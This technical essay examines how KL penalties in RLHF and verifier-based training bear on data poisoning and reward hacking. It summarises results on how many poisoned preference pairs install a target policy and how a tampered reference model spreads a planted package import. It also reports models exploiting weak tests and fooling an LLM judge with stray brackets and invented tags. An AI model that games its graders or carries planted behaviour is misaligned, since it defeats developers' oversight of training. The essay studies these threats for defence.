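An attacker who poisons preference data controls the reward only indirectly, through the comparisons from which the reward model learns the bonus. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how many poisoned comparisons an attacker needs. The attacker chooses a target policy and adds as few preference pairs as possible to a clean dataset so that a learner trained on the combined data ends up close to the target. The learner is close enough when the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities, summed over responses and averaged over prompts, are below a tolerance.

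The assumptions favor the attacker, who knows the whole training setup and can write a pair of responses whose reward-model features differ by any chosen amount. The reward is a weighted sum of those features. The policies are log-linear, meaning that a response's log-probability is also a weighted sum of the features, up to a constant for each prompt. Large language models don't have this structure.

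The central step doesn't depend on it, though. To install a target policy, the attacker gives each response the reward

r(y) = β × ( ln target(y) − ln reference(y) )

Substituting this into the penalized objective cancels the reference model and leaves −β × KL(policy ‖ target), so the best policy is exactly the target. For a target that imports the obscure package in half its solutions, the attacker needs a reward gap of β × ln(49) between the two imports, the same threshold as before. The penalty only scales the reward differences that the attacker has to create, in proportion to β.

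Turning those differences into data is where the number of pairs comes in. Each poisoned pair pulls the reward model's weights toward the attacker's values, while a term in the reward model's own training, with strength λ, pulls them back toward zero. The pull from one pair has a ceiling, because the loss flattens out once the model already predicts the preference confidently. In a stripped-down version with one feature that marks the import and no clean data, the results of Nika and colleagues give the number of pairs as

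λ × (bonus)² / 0.278, rounded up

With λ = 1 and a target of half the solutions, the attacker needs one pair at β = 0.05, five at β = 0.3 and 55 at β = 1. Since the bonus is proportional to β, the number of pairs grows with the square of β.

The theorem for the realistic case, in which clean data is present, has a similar form. The number of pairs is at most on the order of

β² × ( KL(target ‖ reference) − ε′ )²

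divided by a quantity that depends on the data and the policies, plus a term for the size of the clean dataset. Here ε′ is the tolerance, measured in KL. This fits the intuition that a larger β or a more distant target costs the attacker more, but it needs careful reading. It is an upper limit on what a well-informed attacker needs. It doesn't establish that anyone needs that many, so a developer can't use it to certify that a given β is safe.

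The formula also has two technical weaknesses. In the theorem, the clean-data term is proportional to the size of the clean dataset, but in the last line of the proof it is proportional to the size squared. The divisor also includes the difference in features between the target and the policy that the attack produces. As the attack becomes more accurate, this difference shrinks toward zero and the limit grows without bound, although a more accurate attack needn't be much harder.

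A corollary for hitting the target exactly avoids the second problem. Its limit in the one-feature version is (λ × bonus² + 2 × bonus × clean pairs) / 0.278 poisoned pairs. With 1,000 clean pairs, the limit is about 1,400 at β = 0.05 and 8,400 at β = 0.3. Both figures exceed the number of clean pairs because the corollary covers the worst case, in which every clean pair opposes the attacker as strongly as possible. With a great deal of clean data, the limit grows in proportion to β rather than β².

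For DPO, Nika and colleagues do prove a minimum number of poisoned pairs. In the one-feature version with λ = 1 and no clean data, the minimum is about 56 and doesn't depend on β. They conclude that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference model than RLHF does when the target is far away. However, the minimum drops by one for every clean pair, so in this example the theorem guarantees nothing once the developer has about 56 clean pairs. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the result is informative only when the target is distant or the clean dataset is small.

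A more useful limit for a developer comes from differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one record in a dataset changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) argues that sampling from a KL-regularized policy provides this guarantee without added noise. By the formula for the optimum, if one record can change the reward of any response by at most δ, it can change a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(2δ/β). With δ = 0.001 and β = 0.05, that is a change of about 4%. The guarantee weakens quickly as poisoned records accumulate, and a hundred of them could together change a probability by a factor of up to about 55. It also requires a limit on how far one record can move the reward model, which is hard to establish for a large neural network.

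### Enormous rewards for very little KL

Everything above assumes that the policy incurs the full KL penalty for the poisoned behavior. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that under some reward functions a policy can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model. Their paper is about mistaken rewards in general and doesn't discuss poisoning, but an attacker who could shape the reward function would want one with this property.

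The result depends on how the reward is distributed over the reference model's responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a high value falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. Suppose the chance that a response scores above *t* is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. A policy could raise the probability of scoring above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand and otherwise keep the reference model's behavior. Its average reward would rise by at least 10, and its KL divergence would be about 0.02 nats. If the policy instead scored above a million with probability one in 100,000, its average reward would still rise by at least 10, but its KL would be only about 0.0003 nats. Theorem 1 in the paper shows that, for any heavy-tailed distribution, some policy has an average reward above any chosen value and a KL below any chosen positive value,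 however extreme the two choices are.

This method fails when the reward has a light tail. If the chance of scoring above *t* is exp(−t), scoring above 10,000 one time in a thousand takes about 10 nats of KL, and raising the threshold doesn't reduce that amount. By Theorem 2, a limit on KL then also limits the average reward, and the gain in average reward goes to zero as the KL does.

Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result to language models. It multiplies the probability of every response above the threshold by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same and add nothing to the KL. A policy that generates text one token at a time can reproduce the resulting distribution exactly. Together, the three theorems show the effect the paper is named after. If the true quality of responses is light-tailed and the reward has a heavy-tailed error, there are policies whose reward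 grows without limit while their quality gets no better than the reference model's.

Theorem 4 gives the favorable case. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, quality grows without limit as β shrinks. The paper's proof assumes its conclusion in the last line, but the result follows directly from the formula for the optimal policy. When the reward is quality plus error, exp(r/β) is the product of a quality factor and an error factor. Because the two are independent, the optimal policy raises quality exactly as much as it would if there were no error.

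Independence is a strong condition, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. In their example, the reward model makes errors only on middling answers, and the errors average zero at every level of quality. Keeping only the answers with extreme scores then selects middling ones, because only those can have a large error. A poison violates independence by design, since the attacker attaches the error to a chosen behavior.

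Kwa and colleagues then checked whether the scores of actual reward models are heavy-tailed. They tested Starling-7B-alpha and a reward model based on Pythia-1.4B. On 16,000 responses generated by Llama-2-7B-chat, Starling's scores followed a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed. So did the Pythia model's scores on random strings of tokens. Starling's scores on 30,000 random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that might suggest a heavier tail.

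Random sampling says little about rare extremes, so they also searched directly for token strings that Starling scored highly. Llama gave the best one a log-probability of −1,339.7. They worked out what would happen if a policy produced that string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama. The KL divergence would be 0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7), or 13.35 nats, and the average reward would rise by 0.0257. (The paper prints the reward calculation as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), which is 0.019. The stated total is right if the baseline reward was −0.3329, so a minus sign has probably gone missing.)

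At β = 0.05, the KL penalty on the gibberish would be 26 times the gain in reward. With the same 13.35 nats, the policy could instead produce only the best one in roughly 630,000 of its ordinary responses. Here the penalty works as its defenders intend, because it outweighs the reward from gibberish that fools the reward model. However, the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible strings, and the authors don't rule out that a stronger search would find worse ones.

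Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL with a Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to responses whose probability has grown enormously. In the example where the probability of an event rises from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, the KL is 0.02 nats and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 13.8. The paper proves that limiting this divergence also limits the reward when rewards are heavy-tailed. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token strings chosen to attack the reward model, penalizing the Rényi divergence kept the reward model's scores closer to a more trusted reward than the KL penalty did.

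### Pass-or-fail rewards

This construction does not work when the reward can only be 0 or 1, as with a test suite that passes or fails, because it needs rare responses with enormous scores. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to the square root of half the KL. A policy 0.02 nats from the reference model can therefore gain at most 0.1, compared with 10 in the heavy-tailed example. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards to prevent the effect, but warn that clipping rewards can distort a task such as trading, where rare large gains and losses matter.

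A poison needs only a gap in reward that is large compared with β to overcome the penalty, even without heavy tails. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and β = 0.05, the optimal policy's odds of passing are about 485 million times the reference model's. In a hard task, the reference model might solve the problem honestly once in 10,000 attempts and pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests once in 100. The optimal policy would then exploit the flaw in 22% of its responses at β = 0.3 and in 98.6% at β = 0.1. In both cases, the penalty preserves the reference model's undesirable ratio of 100 exploits to each honest solution.

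Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study the general case of a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. When they analyze training without a penalty, part of the pressure toward hacks comes from the hacks the policy already produces, which earn reward and so shape the next update. This part is never negative, and other things equal it grows with the hacks' share of accepted answers. A second part depends on how learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones affects hacks, and it can push the policy toward hacks or away from them.

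Moya and colleagues then ask whether a developer could fix this using only the prompts, responses, verdicts, probabilities and gradients recorded during training. They prove that no method can guarantee to make hacks less common without also making correct answers less common. The proof compares two possible worlds that differ only in which accepted answers are correct. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the training record is the same, and so is any correction based on it. If the correction removes hacks in one world, it removes correct answers in the other. They point out that regularization is a correction of this kind, because it uses only the policy and the verifier.

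In the import example, the entire log of the run, including every test result, would be the same if the obscure package were harmless.

The theorem is about what can be guaranteed for every possible division of accepted answers into right and wrong, but real divisions aren't arbitrary. A reference model trained mostly on decent code will tend to give malicious imports a low probability, and the KL penalty discourages the trained model from raising it. So the penalty can still help against hacks in practice, provided that the reference model was already good and the reward gap is small relative to β. Where those conditions don't hold, Moya and colleagues show that information from outside the training loop can do what the penalty can't. They have someone audit a sample of the accepted answers and use those labels to correct the training update. In their language-model experiment, the verifier's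 reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the audits reversed the decline in correctness.

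## The case for training reasoning models without the penalty

Some developers accept that the penalty helps under the right conditions but still leave it out. They argue that a program that checks answers is much harder to fool than a reward model, that the penalty slows learning, and that a model trained on its own samples stays near its starting point anyway. Lambert makes these points in his lecture. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes TMax, one of the recipes he draws on, which trains models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal, with β set to zero.

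### What the recipes do

A KL term can measure distance from the starting model or from the copy of the policy that generated the current batch of responses. A penalty toward the recent copy keeps each update small but, like a reference reset, doesn't limit how far the updates can move the policy in total. Under the rule that training in *k* stages divides β by *k*, taking a new copy at each of 500 steps would reduce a β of 0.04 to an effective 0.00008 over the whole run, assuming that each step reached its optimum. Only a penalty toward a fixed model limits the total drift, which is what matters for poisoning.

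The trend is toward training without a KL penalty, but some developers still keep a small one. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) set β to 0.001 when training small models on math problems, and describe the penalty as critical to preserving the base model's capabilities.

| Recipe | Year | KL penalty | Reason | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | None | Lets the policy move further from the base model | *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* |
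| Olmo | 2025 | None | Same as GLM-4.5 | *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* |
| Kimi, 2025 report | 2025 | Kept | Training stability | *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* |
| Self-Aligned Reward | 2025 | β = 0.001 | Preserves the base model's capabilities | Han and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | To 2026 | None, and no reference policy | None cited | Lambert |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | None | Faster improvement | Lambert |
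| TMax | 2026 | β = 0 | A small penalty softened collapses but lowered reward | Ivison and colleagues; Lambert |

The two Kimi entries seem to conflict, but they could both be right. The 2025 penalty may have measured distance from a recent copy of the policy, which would steady training without tying the policy to the starting model. Alternatively, the developers may have dropped the penalty between models. Whether a given Kimi model had an anchor depends on which explanation is correct.

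A training library's default β is a poor guide to the value a developer used. Open Instruct's default is 0.05, but TMax uses that codebase with β set to zero, as does a GRPO run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model whose public training log Lambert shows. Han and colleagues set β to 0.001 in verl, another open library. The algorithm's name isn't a reliable guide either, since developers run GRPO both with and without the penalty.

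### Faster learning and room to explore

The simplest reason to drop the penalty is that the model learns more without it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with two sizes of Qwen 2.5. In half the runs, a rule checked the final answer and its format. In the other half, a small language model that could see the correct answer scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out problems.

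| Grader and model size | Starting model | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judging model, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judging model, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the rule as grader, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and the larger one's by almost nothing. The smaller model's figures are averages over three random seeds with a spread of about one point, so the loss is real, but it was measured on only one model and one dataset. The last column is for a substitute that the same paper proposes, which I will leave aside for now.

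Developers also want the model to be free to find new ways of reasoning, and a KL penalty restricts this more when responses are long, because the divergence adds up over every token. If training shifts the model's choices by 0.001 nats per token, a 20,000-token response has a divergence of 20 nats. At β = 0.05 the penalty is then 1.0, which cancels the whole reward for a correct answer, while at β = 0.001 it is 0.02. TMax allows responses of up to 65,536 tokens, so a β that was mild for summaries of Reddit posts could be too strong there.

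Most of that divergence appears unnecessary, based on the formula for the optimal policy. Among policies that always pass, the closest to the reference model is the reference model restricted to its passing responses. Its divergence is the logarithm of one over the reference model's pass rate, regardless of response length. If the reference model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, that is 4.6 nats, so more than 15 of the 20 nats in the example go to changes that the reward doesn't require and that a defender wants to limit.

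The developers' answer has to be that gradient descent can't jump straight to that policy. A network learns to check its work or try several approaches by changing habits that affect thousands of tokens, and a penalty on every token slows the useful changes along with the rest. The eight-point loss fits this explanation, but the explanation is about how training proceeds, so the optimum in the formula isn't evidence for or against it.

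A penalty also requires the trainer to hold a second model in memory and run it over every sampled response. For a 9-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, the frozen copy takes about 18 gigabytes. This seems a minor consideration, because some developers run the reference model even with no penalty. The OLMo 2 run that Lambert shows had the penalty coefficient β at zero and still logged the KL divergence from the reference throughout.

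### Are verifiable rewards harder to exploit?

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the policy producing responses that the reward model could score reliably. This reason doesn't apply to an answer checker, which uses the same rule for every response. Lambert likewise sees a smaller role for the penalty when rewards are verifiable.

The GSM8K results support training without the penalty when a rule grades the answers. Both unpenalized models improved greatly in that setup. When a model graded the answers instead, the larger unpenalized model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, while the judge's scores for the same kind of run rose sharply. The model had learned to add stray brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to give wrong answers high scores even though it had the right answer. Papers often call this kind of grading a verifiable reward, so a developer who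 plans to drop the penalty for that reason should first check whether a program or a model does the verifying.

Even automated tests can miss incorrect solutions. Ivison's team had one AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, write 14,601 terminal tasks, each with tests, and another, GPT-5.6 Sol, audit them. The audit flagged 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9% as leaking the answer in the starting files. Only 7.7% had no flagged problems. The researchers then had the auditor rewrite the faulty tasks and dropped those they couldn't repair, which left 13,565. They didn't report auditing the repaired tasks again.

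A 9-billion-parameter model scored 65.6% on one terminal benchmark after training on the repaired tasks, compared with 59.8% after training on the unrepaired ones. On a harder benchmark the scores were 29.6% and 27.3%, a gap not much larger than the error margins. Ivison and colleagues attribute the gain to the model having fewer shortcuts to learn. The result suggests that test suites written at scale are exploitable by default, and that repairing them can provide a benefit developers might otherwise seek from a KL penalty.

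However, fixing the tests doesn't protect unchecked behavior from drift. A test suite scores one narrow property, which makes it harder to exploit than a reward model but leaves more of the response unchecked. The move from reward models to verifiers has therefore made the penalty less necessary for preventing exploitation of the grader, but more necessary for keeping unchecked behavior close to the reference model.

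How these tasks are produced also matters to an attacker. TMax's tasks come with source files, and one category includes a copy of a software package with a deliberate defect for the model to fix. Ivison's team also trained on a dozen other groups' public task sets to compare them. Without a penalty to outweigh even a small bonus, the only defense is the quality of the tasks and tests.

### What happened when developers removed it

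Ablations, in which researchers remove one component and rerun the training, are more informative than recipes. Han and colleagues ran one by training Qwen3-1.7B on math problems with GRPO. Its average accuracy over five test sets was 53.37% with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and 53.97% without the penalty. Most of that 0.6-point gain came from one test set, GSM-symbolic, where accuracy rose from 67.66% to 69.72%. Accuracy fell slightly on the hardest test set, which consists of competition problems.

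Removing the penalty had the opposite effect on their own method, which adds a second reward for answers that would have been much less likely without the question. This reward favors short, relevant reasoning. Without the penalty, average accuracy fell from 54.13% to 53.31% and average response length fell from 602 to 560 tokens. Their explanation is that the dominant reward, which is correctness with plain GRPO and brevity with the added reward, pushes the model further when the penalty is removed.

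Han and colleagues infer from the small differences that training without the penalty stays stable and close to the base model. Their table reports accuracy and length, neither of which measures distance from the base model. The penalty was also so weak, with β at 0.001, that a divergence of 100 nats would subtract only a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. The result shows that a developer who already uses a tiny β can drop it without losing accuracy, but not what a β of 0.05 would have preserved.

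TMax is a harder test because its training runs were unstable, often collapsing after about 300 steps. The model works through a task over many turns, reading the terminal's output and issuing new commands. According to Lambert, a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it. He gives no figures for either effect.

The team found other ways to keep the runs stable. They computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, and sampled 32 responses to each of 8 prompts rather than 8 responses to each of 32. They also made the test environments more reliable. With that last change, a run that would have collapsed at step 300 could train smoothly to step 1,000. The penalty had been compensating for noisy infrastructure. Removing the noise reduced reward less than the penalty did, which is a good reason to drop a penalty used only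 for stability.

### Does training on its own samples keep a model close?

The most interesting argument on safety is that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point even without a penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) make this argument in *RL's Razor*, which Lambert presents at some length. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a fixed set of example answers. Among models that did equally well on a new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier ability.

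The best predictor found for forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities, was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Many policies can solve a new task, and on this account reinforcement learning tends to end up at one of those closest to the original model.

The difference could have come from either of two features of reinforcement learning: training on responses that the model itself samples, or lowering the probability of bad responses in addition to raising the probability of good ones. In an ablation, training on the model's own samples explained the whole difference, and lowering the probability of bad responses had no visible effect. This result is useful to developers who drop the penalty, because a model still trains on its own samples when β is zero.

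Reinforcement learning can forget less than supervised fine-tuning because a language model's distribution has many peaks, and a policy can shift probability toward those that earn reward without disturbing how it handles everything else. Supervised training on unfamiliar examples has to build probability where the model had almost none. The KL directions might suggest the opposite result, since supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL to a dataset, which forces the model to cover every kind of answer in the data, while the reverse KL lets a policy concentrate on a few. Lambert points out that this intuition assumes a distribution with a single peak.

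In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a model to navigate with directions such as north and east, then tested it with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%.

Sampling from the policy itself protects against some poisons, because a behavior that never appears can't earn reward. TMax uses 256 responses per step for 500 steps, or 128,000 in all. If the starting model would import a package once in a million responses, there is about a 12% chance that the import ever appears. An attacker who could insert example answers into supervised training wouldn't need the model to produce the import first.

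Staying close to the reference model does not protect against a poison that appears and earns reward. In the earlier case, the reference model passes the tests 40% of the time, and 2% of its passing programs import the obscure package. With the original tests, the closest policy that always passes is 0.92 nats away and still imports the package 2% of the time. If an attacker rewrites the tests so that only programs with the package pass, just 0.8% of the reference model's output passes. The closest policy that always passes is then 4.8 nats away and imports the package every time. A training method that reliably found the closest passing policy would therefore learn to always import the package.

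*RL's Razor* gives some reason for optimism about an unrewarded poison, because the solution nearest the starting model is the harmless one. But the finding is only that reinforcement learning ended closer to the starting model than supervised fine-tuning did, which leaves open how far any single habit moved. The tiny transformer that Li and colleagues trained without a KL term also learned from its own samples, yet in one run the share of its accepted answers that were wrong rose from 12.8% to 56%. A shift of that size adds only about half a nat to the divergence, so a model could change its preferred package and still count as close.

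The forward KL, the divergence that predicts forgetting, is more sensitive to lost behavior than to the new behavior that a poison usually adds, so it makes such a shift harder to see. If a policy goes from importing a package in one program out of a thousand to importing it in half, the forward KL is 0.69 nats, while the reverse KL is 2.76 nats.

### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

Lambert describes regularization as returning for agents that use tools, now to protect training from a mismatch between the model that writes the responses and the model that learns from them. In large runs the two always differ slightly, because developers generate responses on one set of machines while updating the weights on another. In TMax, the copy that writes a response can be up to four updates behind. The two sets of machines also run different software and round numbers differently, and small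 errors accumulate over long tasks. In TMax, instability was absent in tasks under five turns and grew once tasks ran past ten.

A standard correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that sampled it. PPO clips that ratio so that no token has too much influence. The ratio is erratic for rare tokens. If a token's probability was 0.001 when it was sampled and is 0.003 now, the ratio is 3, well outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, even though the two distributions barely differ.

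TMax uses DPPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces the ratio with a direct estimate of how far apart the distributions are. DPPO treats each position as a choice between the sampled token and all other tokens, so the total variation distance is the difference between the sampled token's two probabilities, 0.002 in the example. It discards the token's update when this distance exceeds a threshold, which Ivison and colleagues set at 0.1. In their early experiments, DPPO was more stable than ordinary GRPO. GLM-5 uses a method called IcePop, and Kimi's developers set an allowed interval for the logarithm of the ratio. Both methods discard updates outside their limits.

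These limits would not stop a slow poison. Suppose the odds of importing the obscure package grow by a constant factor at every step, so that the share of programs importing it rises from 0.1% to 99.9% over a 500-step run. The import's probability then rises by at most about 0.007 per step, or 0.028 over the four steps by which the sampling copy can lag, which is below the threshold of 0.1. Even a faster poison would lose only some of its updates, because discarding an update doesn't lower the probability.

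Limits on how far the policy moves in each update are still good engineering, and developers can combine them with a penalty toward the starting model. But "regularization" now refers to both, so a run described as regularized or kept within a trust region may only have kept the policy close to where it was a few minutes earlier.

### What a missing KL term can do

An experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) seems at first to contradict the case for dropping the penalty. Kaddour trained a two-layer transformer from scratch to transform short token sequences, such as by reversing them, and rewarded it only when the whole output was right. He compared GRPO without a KL penalty, GRPO with a KL penalty at β = 0.04, and his own method. The table gives the percentage of sequences with any mistake after training, averaged over 20 seeds.

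| Sequence length | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with KL penalty | 14.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
| GRPO without it | 66.6 | 92.5 | Over 95 | Over 95 |
| Target Policy Optimization | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |

Without the penalty, GRPO learned almost nothing on sequences of eight or more tokens. Kaddour calls the KL term GRPO's main stabilizer when rewards are sparse.

The penalty in this experiment, however, measures distance from the copy of the policy that wrote the current batch. Kaddour says this is because the networks start from random weights, so there is no earlier model worth staying close to. At the start of each batch, the policy and the copy are identical, so the divergence and its gradient are zero. The penalty begins to act only when the trainer reuses the same batch for further updates, which Kaddour did four times. It then keeps the policy near the model whose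 responses it is learning from.

In a later test in the same paper, with larger groups of responses, GRPO with the penalty finished at 4.3% error after using each batch once, 37.6% after using it twice, and 6.3% after using it four times. If a single use means a single update, the penalty had no effect in the 4.3% run. The collapse is therefore evidence that reusing data without some limit is dangerous. TMax's developers reached much the same diagnosis and adopted DPPO in response.

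Kaddour's own method builds the limit into the update. It scores a group of responses, standardizes the scores, and trains the policy toward a target for each response proportional to its probability under the sampling policy times the exponential of its standardized score. The optimum under a KL penalty has the same form, but here it is applied to a few sampled responses, with the sampling policy as the reference. When he removed the sampling policy's probabilities from the target, error on the ten-token task went above 99%, so the method needed some reference, though a very recent one was enough.

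One of Kaddour's ablations is relevant to unchecked behavior. When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, GRPO has no reward difference to learn from, and many developers discard such groups, as TMax does. In Kaddour's setting, discarding them raised GRPO's error from 6.3% to 29.7%. He suggests that the tied groups had been pulling the policy back toward the sampling copy after other groups had moved it.

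With a fixed reference model, the same mechanism would act on the import example. Suppose 32 programs all pass and half of them use the obscure package. If the trainer discards the group, the penalty can't correct that mix. With β at zero, discarding the group does no harm, because every response has the group's average reward and would have produced no update. As a model gets better at its tasks and more groups pass in full, chance drift in its choice of package should slow down, which is a modest point in favor of the recipes without a penalty.

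### Gradient regularization as a substitute

When the grader is a reward model or a judge, most researchers agree that something has to replace the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* proposes keeping the policy where the grader is accurate, without keeping it near the starting model. The idea is that quality changes gradually, so if two nearly identical responses get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong. A policy on a sharp peak in the reward, where small changes cause a large drop, has probably found an error in the grader.

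The method penalizes sharpness through the size of the training gradient. Let L be the training loss and φ the model's weights. The update is

φ ← φ − η∇L(φ) − η(γ/2) × [ ∇L(φ + ε∇L(φ)) − ∇L(φ) ] / ε

Here η is the learning rate, γ sets the strength of the regularization, and ε is the size of a small trial step. The trainer computes the gradient, takes the trial step along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients approximates how the squared size of the gradient changes, and subtracting it steers training toward flatter regions. In one experiment, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent sampling the responses.

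On GSM8K, the method beat both the KL penalty and no regularization in all four comparisons. The margins were widest when a judging model was the grader. The researchers also tested the method with a reward model on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. They tuned the strength of each method separately and used GPT-4.1 Nano to compare the answers with reference responses.

| Win rate (%) | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
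|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularization | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

With a learned reward, the KL penalty clearly beat no regularization in these results, but it wasn't the best method, at least for small models.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model was also trained on MATH, a set of harder problems, with a rule-based grader that could not be fooled outright. Without regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 14.3% by step 1,000, while the gains on the easiest fifth held. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth reached 16.2%. The drop without regularization is under one point, but it shows that training on a correct reward can trade one ability against another even when the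 average score goes up.

The theory behind the method assumes a policy that chooses from a continuous range of actions, but a language model chooses among discrete tokens, so the case for using the method on text depends on the experiments. According to the paper, the method could also favor a peak that is flat but wrong.

A rewarded poison can produce a flat peak in the reward. If every passing program earns a bonus for importing the obscure package, a policy that always imports it gets the bonus on every response. Small changes to the rest of the program don't affect that bonus, so the gradient is small and the regularizer has little to penalize. The regularizer doesn't correct an unrewarded poison either, because the update depends only on the current weights and reward. If the policy's preferred package drifts by chance, no term pulls it back toward the starting model. Gradient regularization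 can replace the KL penalty as a guard against a grader's mistakes, but its results give no reason to think it can replace the penalty as an anchor to the starting model.

### Measured drift in features that no one rewards

If the penalty matters, training without it should change features of the responses that the reward ignores. Researchers most often record length. Han and colleagues trained four models with GRPO and a reward that only checked whether the correct answer appeared. The average response grew by 70% for Gemma3-1B, from 1,097 to 1,866 tokens, and by 35% for Qwen3-4B, but shrank by 47% for Phi-3.5-mini and by 8% for Qwen3-1.7B.

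Those runs used the β of 0.001. Qwen3-1.7B, the only model with reported results for training without the penalty, averaged 763 tokens with it and 779 without. A penalty that small doesn't keep length from changing, and removing it makes little difference. Length is a poor stand-in for an arbitrary package, though. Longer reasoning can make a correct answer more likely, in which case the reward favors it, and the models that wrote less may have been dropping text that led to wrong answers.

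The same paper uses GPT-4o to label reasoning habits in Qwen3-1.7B's answers, such as checking a result or enumerating cases. On competition problems, the share of answers that enumerated cases rose from 37.4% in the base model to 49.0% after GRPO. Training did not reward enumeration directly, but enumeration may also help solve the problems. TMax shows a similar pattern with β at zero. The model's turns and commands grew longer for the first 150 steps as its performance improved, then leveled off and became somewhat unstable later in training.

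The brackets and invented tags in the GSM8K runs are the clearest case of text becoming unreadable, and the judge was rewarding them. For features with no plausible link to the reward, the nearest thing to a measurement is the KL divergence in the OLMo 2 run. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this a healthy shape, and it is for checking that a run hasn't broken. But the curve combines every change in the model's responses, so a policy that had learned to reason better could produce much the same curve as one that had also switched to a different package.

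## The case that the reference model is the weak point

Every calculation so far assumes that the reference model is worth staying close to. That assumption can fail in three ways. The reference may already be poisoned when reinforcement learning begins. It may be clean but only roughly imitate the trustworthy people whose text it learned from. Or the developer may replace it partway through training with a policy that has already drifted.

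### A reference that already contains the poison

Suppose an attacker tampered with an earlier stage of training, so that the reference model imports the obscure package in 20% of its passing programs and in none of its failing ones. As before, the reference model passes the tests 40% of the time and β is 0.3. It therefore imports the package in 8% of all its programs. The optimal policy passes 94.9% of the time and still imports the package in 20% of its passing programs. The package now appears in 19% of all programs, even though no test favors it. As Korbak and colleagues' argument predicts, the penalty has kept the reference model's proportions among passing programs, including the share the attacker planted.

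The growth is larger on hard tasks. If the reference model passes once in a hundred attempts, the import appears in 0.2% of its programs, which a developer reading samples could easily miss. After training with β at 0.05, the import appears in nearly 20%.

The penalty then makes the import harder to remove. Suppose the developer notices the package and deducts some reward from every program that uses it. Cutting its share of passing programs from 20% to 1% requires a deduction of β × ln(24.75), which is 0.96 at β = 0.3, or nearly the whole reward for passing the tests. The deduction must be this large because, at a 1% share, it has to offset the penalty term, which adds 0.90 to the reward of each program with the import and subtracts 0.06 from the reward of each program without it. At β = 0.05, the required deduction is only 0.16.

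A developer who knows about the package can train the import away. Reverse KL penalizes dropped behaviors lightly, so removing the import entirely adds only 0.21 nats to the divergence. Even at β = 0.3, a test that failed every program with the import would cut the share of programs containing it to about 0.8%. But the penalty was appealing because the developer didn't need to know what the attacker wanted. If the reference is poisoned, the penalty also preserves poisoned features that the developer has never thought to check.

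Hahm and colleagues built a starting model whose better answers to "can you" prompts tend to mention the word "AI". Besides picking the best of several samples, they trained it with DPO and with PPO, using an objective that includes a KL penalty toward the biased starting model. Before training, 19.4% of its answers to 500 test prompts contained the word, and under both methods the rate converged to 100%. The habit had spread well beyond prompts containing "can you", which made up only about a quarter of the test set, as implied by the starting model's rates of 42.4% on prompts with the phrase and 11.8% on the rest.

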